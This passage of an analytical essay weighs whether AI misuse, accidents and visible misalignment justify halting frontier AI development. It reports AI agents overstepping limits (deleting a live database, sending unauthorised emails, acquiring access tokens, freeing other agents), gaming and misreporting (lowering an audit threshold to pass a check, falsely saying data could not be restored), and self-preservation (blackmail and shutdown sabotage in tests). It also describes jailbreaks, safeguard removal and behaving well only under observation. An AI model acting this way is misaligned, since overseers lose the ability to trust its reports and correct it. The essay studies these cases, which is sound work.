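Even if investigators prove the chatbot's part, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want frontier development to stop, doubt that this would be enough. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict two replies from AI companies. Companies would say that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. They would also say that the terrorist fooled the model only because it was too stupid, so the next one should be smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they may be too cynical.

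Both replies have some merit. AI might well help design the vaccine, and people who owe their lives to AI will be reluctant to restrict it. But somebody still has to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of people, and a better model would shorten those stages much less than the design.

Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos, in the operations it described, apart from one case of unauthorised copying. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the models' intelligence prevented misuse, because Fable has stricter safeguards than the older models and the general public cannot use Mythos.

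### Weights that nobody can recall

Filters and bans work only while a developer controls its model, and a developer that publishes the weights gives up that control. It can train refusals into the model beforehand, but users can train them out. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model. Protective methods can only make removing them more laborious.

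Reversing a model's protections does not yet take much work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, describes research in which training a model on fewer than 100 examples reversed some of them. Removing dangerous material from the data before pretraining seems to hold up better. This would help most where the danger comes from particular knowledge, as with some weapons, and less where it comes from a general skill such as programming.

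This implicates frontier developers only because open-weight models are not far behind the frontier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that they trail the best closed models by six months to a year. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model that can do what today's most capable model does within about a year. A company that never publishes its weights still influences when that happens, because rivals learn from its successes and sometimes from its outputs.

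One way to learn from a model's outputs is *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic first reported covert distillation of Claude in February 2026. It says it has since disrupted further attempts by seven Chinese laboratories, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copies. Anthropic is accusing its competitors, but the technical point about safeguards does not depend on who did the copying.

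A common way to decide whether to publish a model is to ask about its *marginal risk*, meaning how much its release would add to the danger from existing models and other technologies. The question is sensible, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can add up to a large one. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so the release added little that people could not already download. Developers can use the same reasoning for each later model without anyone having to decide whether the total risk is acceptable.

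### More people able to do harm

The number of people who can do serious harm matters because very few of them want to. A rough formula is

**expected attackers = people able × share willing × share who get past the safeguards**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people know how to make a dangerous pathogen without AI, and that one person in a million would use one. The expected number of attackers is then 0.03, or about a 3% chance that there is one, and AI safeguards don't change that. Now suppose a new model enables another 3 million people to make one. Without safeguards, that adds 3 expected attackers. Safeguards that stop 90% of them leave 0.3, which is still ten times the original figure. The safeguards would have to stop 99% to bring the addition down to 0.03. If anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, the safeguards will stop almost no one.

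The formula leaves out the equipment and materials that a would-be killer still needs and a chatbot cannot supply. But it also leaves out that people determined to do harm try harder than ordinary users. A filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests may therefore stop far fewer than 90% of dangerous people. In the Mexican intrusion, for example, Anthropic said that the hacker kept probing Claude until he got past its guardrails.

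In hacking, the first term of the formula seems to be growing. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a lone political activist and several separate criminals who each kept up attacks on many victims. According to the report, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates the more dangerous users from the less dangerous. The intruder at the Monterrey waterworks, who knew little about industrial systems until Claude pointed one out, fits that conclusion.

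The evidence is much thinner in biology. Anthropic said its five cases did not show an imminent threat, and the scientists in them were already trained. A government that wanted to argue for a halt on these grounds would need to know how much a model helps someone without that training.

### Evidence that filters cannot hold

The case for narrow fixes depends on safeguards keeping pace with the models they protect. They may not, and there is already some evidence of this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a test in which people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model. They often succeeded on some of the ten test questions, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A filter that looks secure in a company's own tests may therefore fail within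 a week once the public tries to break it.

Bans have a similar problem. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down the accounts behind a service that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where the company does not operate, but the operator was back within days. The service also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so even a perfect filter at one company would only have shifted those requests to another.

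These failures are suggestive, but nobody died, and the safeguards on Anthropic's strongest models have a better record. Stronger evidence would be a mass-casualty attack, or the prolonged loss of power or water to a city, in which all of the following held:

- the attacker could not have managed it without AI;
- the help came from a model with the best safeguards then available, or from an open-weight model that matched what such a model could do;
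- developers had already repaired the weakness that earlier attackers used, and the attacker found another;
- defenders had access to equally good models and still could not prevent the harm.

An attack that met only the first condition might just show that one company had been careless. The fourth condition matters because meeting it would remove the argument that better AI is the best protection against AI.

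Biology may also impose a limit that engineering cannot remove. Somebody developing a vaccine and somebody planning a weapon may ask about how a virus escapes the immune system in identical words. Anthropic concluded from its own cases that no filter can allow all the good uses of such knowledge while blocking the bad ones, because a filter cannot detect the user's intent. The company proposed to offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it had checked, and did not conclude that it should stop training models.

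### Limits on release before a halt to training

If the danger comes from strangers using a model, the natural response is to keep it from them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should publish a model's weights only after it meets concrete, testable safety criteria, and that a model nobody can release safely "must not be released at all." The developer could still train it and let vetted laboratories use it to look for medicines. This would keep more of the benefits than halting development would, and address the cause of the harm more directly. An incident that shows only that filters fail is therefore a reason to restrict release before considering a halt.

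However, this reply depends on the model's abilities staying inside the company. Thieves might steal the weights, or a rival might distil the model through customer accounts that look respectable. Most importantly, another developer might reach the same level a year later and publish its model. A limit on release therefore has to bind every developer that could do this, in every country, which takes much of the same international agreement that is so hard to get for a halt. If governments could not get that agreement, slowing the frontier might be one of the few ways left to delay the point at which anyone can download a model with the same abilities. It would work only to the extent that trailing developers depend on the leading ones.

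Limits on release also don't stop an owner from misusing its own system. A security service that trained a model to find and track dissidents would have no reason to release it, and would be very unlikely to ban itself from using it. Stopping this misuse would take either outside control over what the owner does with the model or a decision not to train it.

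## Accidents: when a malfunction counts against the technology

When harm is accidental, there is no malicious user to ban, so people look for the fault and fix it. This usually works, and it can work for AI too. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that, in use, missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. To some extent, then, it was predicting sepsis in patients whose doctors had already spotted it. The mistake is embarrassing, but it is hardly a reason to stop building such tools, because an engineer can find it, remove the antibiotics from the data and retrain the tool.

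An accident starts to count against a technology when investigators cannot find the fault, or when they fix it but still have good reason to expect another accident from a different combination of faults.

### Finding the cause

On 27 January 1967, a fire in the cabin of Apollo 1 killed its three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the fire as an example of an accident that people could learn from. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could work backwards to the likely cause. They suspected a copper wire that had lost its insulation where a door rubbed against it, close to a cooling line that tended to leak. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin made the fire worse. The crew could not open the hatch without first venting the cabin, and the vent controls were behind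 the flames. NASA built a new spacecraft, which by Yudkowsky and Soares's count worked on fifteen of the next sixteen missions.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers do nothing comparable. When a model does something nobody asked for, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, and perhaps adds an instruction against it. They compare the industry to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without realising that mercury was poisoning them. Their example is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases that ended in psychosis and suicide.

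Investigators never established for certain what started the Apollo 1 fire, but they knew enough to remove the conditions that had made a spark deadly. NASA took out much of the flammable material, changed the cabin air used for launch and fitted a hatch that opened outward within seconds. An incomplete diagnosis can still be useful if it identifies something whose removal will prevent a repeat.

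By that standard, AI developers do sometimes find causes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was so fawning that the company began withdrawing it three days later. In its review, OpenAI blamed several changes to the training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening the reward that had kept flattery in check. That explains why the update made the flattery worse, but not why the earlier version also flattered people.

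*Interpretability* research tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs. One experiment at OpenAI in 2025 came fairly close to finding the cause of a malfunction. Researchers trained models on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, and the models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. The researchers then found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the change. Strengthening the pattern increased the bad behaviour, weakening it reduced the behaviour, and a little more training on good answers largely removed the behaviour. But the researchers had created the fault themselves, so they knew when it had appeared and could compare the model with one that didn't have it. In the same year, Anthropic researchers traced the steps by which a model reached particular answers, and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter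 of the prompts they tried.

Yudkowsky and Soares were therefore too sweeping when they wrote that nobody could analyse in detail what goes wrong inside a model, though they were right about the usual case in 2025. The tools have improved since, and each accident should be judged by whether the developer can name a cause, remove it and correctly predict where the behaviour will disappear.

Whether a developer can find the cause of an accident affects what a halt could achieve. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no astronauts for about 20 months, and the halt ended because the engineers knew what to change and changed it. A developer that cannot find the cause has more reason to fear its next model but less idea of what to do with a pause. It could spend the time on interpretability, though nobody could say beforehand how long that would take.

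### Accidents that no single repair prevents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some technologies even a perfect investigation would not prevent the next accident. He set out the theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, and the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarises it. Most accidents are *component-failure accidents*, in which a part, a procedure or a person fails and somebody could have prevented it. In a *system accident*, two or more failures, often small, combine in a way no designer foresaw. Operators could have handled each failure alone, but the combination confuses them and defeats the safeguards.

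Perrow's model case was the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Pumps stopped, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed. The operators therefore did not know that the reactor was losing cooling water, and they cut back the emergency supply, which Perrow says they had been trained to do. He counts four failures, three of which had happened before without serious consequences.

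Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways while operators have only indirect information about what is going on. The other is *tight coupling*, which means that a failure spreads before anybody can step in, because the process cannot wait, the steps cannot change order and there is little slack. Perrow's examples show how the two can come apart:

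| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple (linear) interactions** | Assembly line | Dam |
| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear plant |

Perrow argued that system accidents are inevitable, however rare they may be and however hard people try to prevent them, only in systems where failures are both surprising and hard to stop. A university is full of surprises, but it can recover from them, for example by finding someone to take an absent lecturer's class. Nobody can stop a dam failure once it starts, though everyone understands what is happening. Perrow concluded that if an accident in a system with both features could kill hundreds at once or contaminate a large area, society should abandon the technology, scale it back sharply or redesign it completely.

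The worst accidents he studied did not fit his theory well, because people could have prevented them. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) he recalled that in 1984 he had expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but he classed neither as a normal accident, because managers had failed to put safety first. He thought the same of the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people.

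This weakens his theory more than his advice, because a plant is not very safe if its safety depends on managers resisting pressure to cut corners for forty years. Perrow blamed such pressure partly on competition. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement also blamed competition for making it hard for any AI company to slow down alone.

He also warned against taking comfort from the rarity of catastrophes. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They weren't, because the wind, the time of day or the distance from the nearest town happened to be favourable. An AI agent that wipes a test server by mistake may have been harmless only through similar luck.

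### The reply from organisations that rarely fail

Perrow's best-known opponents studied what they called *high-reliability organisations*, such as air traffic control and the crews of aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work for years with few disasters. They think these organisations succeed through expertise, constant attention to small failures and letting front-line staff depart from foolish rules. If they are right, an AI developer with a bad accident record needs a better safety culture but has no particular reason to stop development.

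*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both camps misdescribed the systems they were debating. Air traffic control, for example, is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow's chart also predicts accident rates badly. Airliners and nuclear weapons are in his dangerous corner, yet airliners crash very rarely and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Mining, which he rated much lower, has always been dangerous.

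They object to abandoning a technology because Perrow considered only one way of making it safer, which was to add backups and alarms. These add complexity and sometimes cause the accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and melted part of the core. Engineers had installed it as an extra safety feature. But engineers can also remove a hazard altogether or loosen the coupling, which is often cheaper and more effective.

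*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives a version of the argument that is more damaging to the optimists and more relevant to AI. It notes that, by the optimists' own description, people in high-reliability organisations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing", and contrasts this with the Space Shuttle. Foam broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank during launches for two decades without NASA fully understanding why, and the Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 safety waivers outstanding on its 4,000 or so most critical components.

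A frontier AI developer is much more like the Shuttle programme than a control tower. Even if its safety culture is excellent, its staff learn how a system behaves mainly by testing it, so they cannot have nearly complete knowledge of it. They also replace the system every few months, which gives them little time to get used to it.

On Perrow's two scales, a large model is about as interactively complex as anything people have built, but how tightly coupled it is depends mostly on what people connect it to. A model that can issue commands to a power station is much more tightly coupled than one that drafts letters for a clerk to check. Perrow's argument therefore supports loosening the connections before it supports a halt to development. It would count against scale-up only if more capable models inevitably came with tighter coupling. They do tend to be somewhat more tightly coupled, because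 people give better models longer tasks and check them less, and not having to check is a large part of what people pay for. But people choose how to use a model, and a regulator could in principle forbid unchecked use in power stations without stopping any training runs.

### From one reactor to an industry

After the accident in Three Mile Island's second reactor on 28 March 1979, the blame spread in stages. In a petition dated the next day, which the NRC reproduced in *Suspension of All Operating Licenses* (1979), a Pennsylvanian named William Lochstet argued that the fuel had melted after a milder fault than the official safety analyses assumed. He concluded that the analyses were wrong and that the licences based on them should be suspended or revoked. The NRC did not go that far, but in May it ordered other reactors by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, to stay shut until their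 owners had made changes. On 2 July, according to a *TMI chronology* published by the campaign group TMIA, it ordered the undamaged first reactor at Three Mile Island to stay shut indefinitely. It also paused new licences and construction permits for the whole industry. President Carter endorsed that pause on 7 December but wanted it over within six months, according to an NRC letter of April 1980. On 28 February 1980 the commission let a new reactor in Tennessee load fuel and run at low power for tests. The NRC's account, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, dates the last application for a construction permit of that era to 1978, so the accident cannot be the only reason American utilities stopped ordering reactors.

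Lochstet's argument is the one to look for in AI. He claimed that the accident had refuted the method the authorities used to judge all reactors safe, so he did not need to show that every reactor had a sticking valve. An AI accident would count against frontier development in the same way if the model had passed the tests every developer relies on, and those tests had ruled out that kind of failure. Developers would then have lost their grounds for calling the other models safe, even if none of those models had yet failed.

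### A death and a deleted database

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death, but it had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable over long conversations. It introduced parental controls in September. Other families have brought similar suits.

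The case reached rung 3 of the ladder (liability) and also led to patches (rung 1). It went no higher partly because ChatGPT was a product already on sale. The grieving parents could sue the company, and a court can award damages or order changes to a product without considering the next training run. OpenAI also had a specific problem to fix.

The case is stronger on the five tests than that response implies. Sycophancy comes from training, other developers' models share it, and no patch has removed it. The one test the case may fail is whether the hazard grows with capability. A better model might be quicker to recognise that a teenager is in danger and steer him toward help. It might also be better company, which could make him less likely to turn to the people who could help him. Until somebody measures which effect is larger, deaths like this one support strict rules for chatbots much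 more clearly than they support a halt.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an app. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, so vague instructions alone don't explain the deletion. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

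This accident reached only rung 1, for fairly good reasons. Nobody was hurt, the data was recovered, and Replit could prevent a repeat without knowing why the model had issued the command. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked, which is what a person might write after such a blunder but doesn't establish the cause. Separating the databases works whatever the cause, because it loosens the coupling, much as Leveson and her colleagues would advise. But it doesn't change the model, so the next customer who gives a similar agent access to something irreplaceable will be relying on the model again.

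Perrow noticed that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B without checking for plants that had both and no accident. Judging the Replit case likewise requires knowing how many agents had the same access that summer and deleted nothing. The model was alarmingly unreliable if there were only ten, but if there were ten million, it may have made such mistakes less often than the programmers it replaced. Without that number, one deleted database is very weak evidence about whether the next model will be safer.

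### One model behind many products

Replit built its agent on other companies' models, as most sellers of AI products do. When many products share a *base model*, one defect in it can cause a *common failure*, in which seemingly separate products fail together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pharmacy has one AI system check prescriptions and another check the first one's work, and that each misses 1% of dangerous errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 error in 10,000. Now suppose that the two run on the same base model, and that a tenth of each system's misses come from a blind spot in that model. The chance that both miss an error becomes

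**0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011**

or about 1 in 925, nearly eleven times as high. If all the misses came from the shared blind spot, the chance would be 1 in 100 and the second check would be worthless. It could even do harm by making the pharmacist less careful. Leveson and her colleagues describe something similar in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers launched in cold weather partly because they trusted a backup seal, and the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

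A shared model causes a common failure only if the defect is in the base model, survives whatever training and filters each customer adds, and is triggered in many places at about the same time. Replit's careless permissions were not part of the base model, so they endangered only Replit's customers. The scheduling program that misreads 4 March as 3 April would be a local nuisance in one hospital. If 300 hospitals had bought schedulers from a dozen firms that all used the same model, they would all misread the date on the same day, and none could send its dialysis patients to a nearby hospital.

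The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 came close to this pattern. It reached hundreds of millions of users within days. The withdrawal reached them just as quickly because a company that runs its own model can correct every copy at once. If the model's weights had been published, each user would have had to install the correction, and many would never have done so.

A failure shared by systems that run on the same model is mainly a reason to avoid depending on one model. Perrow's remedy was modularity, which here would mean running the second prescription checker on a different company's model or having a human pharmacist do the job. Such a failure becomes evidence against scale-up itself in two circumstances. If frontier training becomes so expensive that only two or three companies can afford it, customers will have fewer independent models to choose from. And if rival models have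 the same blind spots because their developers trained them on similar data by similar methods, buying from two suppliers will protect customers much less than it seems to.

### Resilience instead of a halt

Some researchers who take advanced AI very seriously would direct the effort elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences in which alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend) is only one part. They consider *resilience*, society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them, the most neglected part. They also want serious reform of the institutions that organise knowledge, work and government. They concede that slowing change can provide valuable time, but criticise people who treat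 slower progress in capabilities as the main way to stay safe.

This is a strong position on accidents. A society can prepare for failures it cannot predict. Dulac and colleagues make the same point about ships, which carry lifeboats even though nobody can list every way of sinking. Lemkin got his database back because he could restore an earlier version, whatever had gone wrong inside the model. Hospitals that keep a paper schedule and pharmacies that keep a pharmacist would be protected against a whole class of malfunctions, including those of existing models, which a halt to development would not address.

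Resilience helps less when harm is irreversible. After a death like Adam Raine's, institutions can at most make the next one less likely. Resilience also takes time to build, and Kapoor and his colleagues themselves argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI capabilities do. They find this partly reassuring because slow adoption also limits how quickly AI can transform society, and they may well be right about hospitals and banks. It is much less reassuring about accidents inside an AI company, which starts using each new model long before any hospital does.

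## Visible misalignment: the strongest case and the reasons it is discounted

Visible misalignment, in which a model works competently but pursues something its developers did not want, counts against frontier AI development more directly than misuse or accidents do. A company can ban a thief who uses its model, and a hospital can replace a scheduler that misreads dates. Neither remedy helps much with a misaligned model, because there is no culprit to ban and a more competent version may be more dangerous. Most people have still discounted visible misalignment, and some of their reasons are good.

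### How it does on the five tests

The programmer asked the coding agent for a faster program, and neither a user nor an attacker told it to doctor the timings. That behaviour came from training, which had presumably rewarded high scores without checking closely enough how the model earned them. Developers can sometimes identify their mistake. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, lists several training errors, including a production run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Such an error is a fairly weak reason for a halt, because the developer can avoid repeating it. Misalignment that appears when training has gone to plan is more worrying.

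It is less clear that the hazard grows with capability. A stronger model can do more damage, but it might also be less inclined to misbehave. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Anthropic concedes in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the relevant abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale".

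Greater capability may also make misalignment harder to detect, which is not true of most faults. A sepsis predictor, for example, does not learn to hide the cases it misses, but a model that can tell when people are watching might behave well only then. If a developer sees half as many incidents with its new model, the model may be misbehaving half as often, or it may be misbehaving as often as before while the developer misses half of the incidents.

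A pause at one company would not be enough, because rival developers train their models in similar ways and there is decent evidence that the models share the fault. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in 2025 that models from across the industry, including Anthropic's, would blackmail a user in some simulations to avoid being shut down. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also looks for the problem at several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from agents that companies use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study. METR's president discussed patterns across the industry in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

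Retraining can make the behaviour rare, but developers may not know what else they have taught the model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra pointed out that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, yet it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. A model that has learned to behave well only when it recognises a test would get the same score as one that has stopped misbehaving altogether.

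Much of this behaviour also appears before release, when product rules do not apply. One of the two models at the centre of Anthropic's August report was used only inside the company.

### Four grades of evidence

In its June 2026 progress report, METR plotted incidents involving agents on two scales, deceptiveness and overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended). Both scales measure how bad the behaviour was. How spontaneous it was matters at least as much to someone deciding whether to halt development. A threat that a user coaxed out of a chatbot was about equally likely whether or not scaling up AI leads to loss of control, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

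The weakest grade is therefore a prompted statement. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that had been live for about 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by the users it was answering. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares count the episode among the warning signs that people ignored. It reflected badly on how carefully xAI tested updates, but it could not show that Grok was pursuing a goal, because a model trained on a large part of the internet can write like a Nazi or like a saint, depending on the text that comes before.

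Behaviour in a contrived test is somewhat better evidence, because the model acts as well as talks. In August and September 2025 the research group Palisade offered prizes of up to $1,000 for examples of agents misbehaving. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes the nine winners out of 295 entries. In one, an agent had to audit a file of transactions and pass an automatic check of its work. The audit program had a bug that made it report no suspicious transactions, and the check failed the audit for finding too few. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000, typed a new total into the report and passed. It then fixed the bug but left the threshold at 1,000. When the testers asked how it had done the job, it declined to say.

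An accountant who did this would probably lose their job. But under the original limit only two transactions were suspicious, and the check required at least five, so the agent could not have passed honestly. It could still have admitted failure. Contestants were also free to refine their prompts until an agent misbehaved, and the judges looked for entries with "viral potential". Turtayev and colleagues did not vary the prompts to find out which details mattered. The experiment therefore showed that an agent could behave this way, but not how often or why.

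The third grade is unprompted behaviour in training or internal use. In early 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. NDTV reported that the model had also aggressively acquired authentication tokens, the digital keys that give access to accounts, when Anthropic's staff tried it out. No contestant had designed these situations to catch the model misbehaving. Anthropic still rated the overall risk of sabotage by the model as "very low but not negligible". A few rare cases cannot settle whether the model was merely too eager to finish its work or would have ignored more important limits with more at stake, because either kind of model might well send the same emails.

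Harmful action against outsiders, such as the July breach of Hugging Face, is the strongest grade. The harm is real, and the victim has its own records, so the public does not have to rely entirely on the developer's account.

The grades are only a rough guide. Researchers can repeat a contrived test many times, changing one detail at a time, to learn what causes the behaviour. That is harder to learn from a breach, which happens once, under whatever settings the company was using. The best evidence would be a breach that investigators could then reproduce in a controlled test on several companies' models.

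### Low risk because of limited ability

A developer can argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe because it could not, because it would not, or because somebody would catch it in time. Anthropic distinguished these three reasons in a 2025 pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4. Which reason a developer relies on matters a great deal, because some hold for longer than others.

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. This was one step worse than its previous rating of "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic's first claim in the report is that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave seriously without the company noticing. Several later claims depend on this one, since seeing no misconduct is reassuring only if Anthropic would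 have noticed any that occurred.

In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that the public version left out, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

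The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. A company is unlikely to push its reviewers to call its evidence inadequate, so the criticisms are more credible because they were published despite Anthropic's power to veto them.

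Limited ability is a good reason to feel safe about a particular model, but scale-up steadily removes it. A simple formula shows how much can depend on it:

**risk = P(the model tries) × P(it is able) × P(nobody stops it)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of trying something catastrophic, a 1% chance of being able to carry it out and a 20% chance of not being stopped. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.02%. Now suppose that its successor is just as inclined to try and just as closely watched, but has a 50% chance of being able to carry it out. The risk rises fiftyfold, to 1%. To bring it back to 0.02% by monitoring alone, the company would have to cut the chance of failing to stop an attempt from 20% to 0.4%, even though the new model is more capable.

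Better alignment training could reduce the first number instead. But if Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk, the company could not be sure the training had worked. The review is therefore a poor argument for halting in October 2026, when METR agreed the risk was low. It is a better argument for making further scale-up conditional on safeguards that would be enough if the model *were* able.

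There are signs that models' limited ability is becoming less reassuring. In November METR reviewed the same report's section on AI that automates research, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. ai.rud.is noted that the models did so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer tell strong models apart. Two weeks after METR's review, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure. A company that relies on its model being incapable may therefore find out late that the model has become capable.

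METR had run into the same problem earlier in the year. Reviewing Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", among other faults. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research.

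### Artificial tests, role-play and rarity

People who discount visible misalignment often object first that the tests are artificial. In another of the winning entries that Turtayev and colleagues describe, an agent had the job of sending faulty AI systems to be deleted, and one of those systems, a script the contestant had written, persuaded it to release them both. The entry doesn't show how often agents free one another in ordinary use, but the objection is much weaker against the claim that this can happen. Crash tests are artificial too, and engineers still learn from them which parts of a car give way.

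Developers sometimes use a similar argument about real incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders resulted from "misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. As with the July breach, a misconfiguration can explain how a model got out but not why it then attacked anyone.

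The next objection is that the model may only be playing a part. Models learn from many stories about rogue machines, and a test that resembles one may prompt the model to continue it. In the 2025 blackmail study, however, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is hard to reconcile with the model playing a part for the testers. It also suggests that a model may behave well in a test partly because it recognises the test.

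An email that a model sends while role-playing still affects the person who receives it, but whether the model was role-playing matters for predicting the next incident. A developer may be able to avoid the cues that trigger a role, whereas a model with a settled aim would look for opportunities without them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows which of the two explains the early cases of deception.

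Rarity is a better reason for calm, but how much it reassures depends on the kind of harm. Turtayev and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow it. If a later model did something similar in one task out of a million, a company whose agents carried out ten million tasks a day would have ten cases daily. That would be alarming if a single action could cause a catastrophe, but a tendency this rare would hardly ever produce a catastrophe that required a model to misbehave consistently for weeks. Anthropic made much the same distinction in its 2025 pilot report, where it found strong reassurance against harms that need long and reliable execution and less against one-off actions.

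Finally, developers can often train a behaviour away quickly, which makes it look like an ordinary bug. That is a good reason to discount the behaviour if the training also removes it in situations the training didn't cover. The history of one chatbot suggests that a company may stop checking well before it knows whether this has happened.

### Sydney and what counts as a warning

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, the project's internal code name. It told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. Within days Microsoft limited conversations to a few exchanges, which largely stopped the outbursts without requiring an explanation of what caused them.

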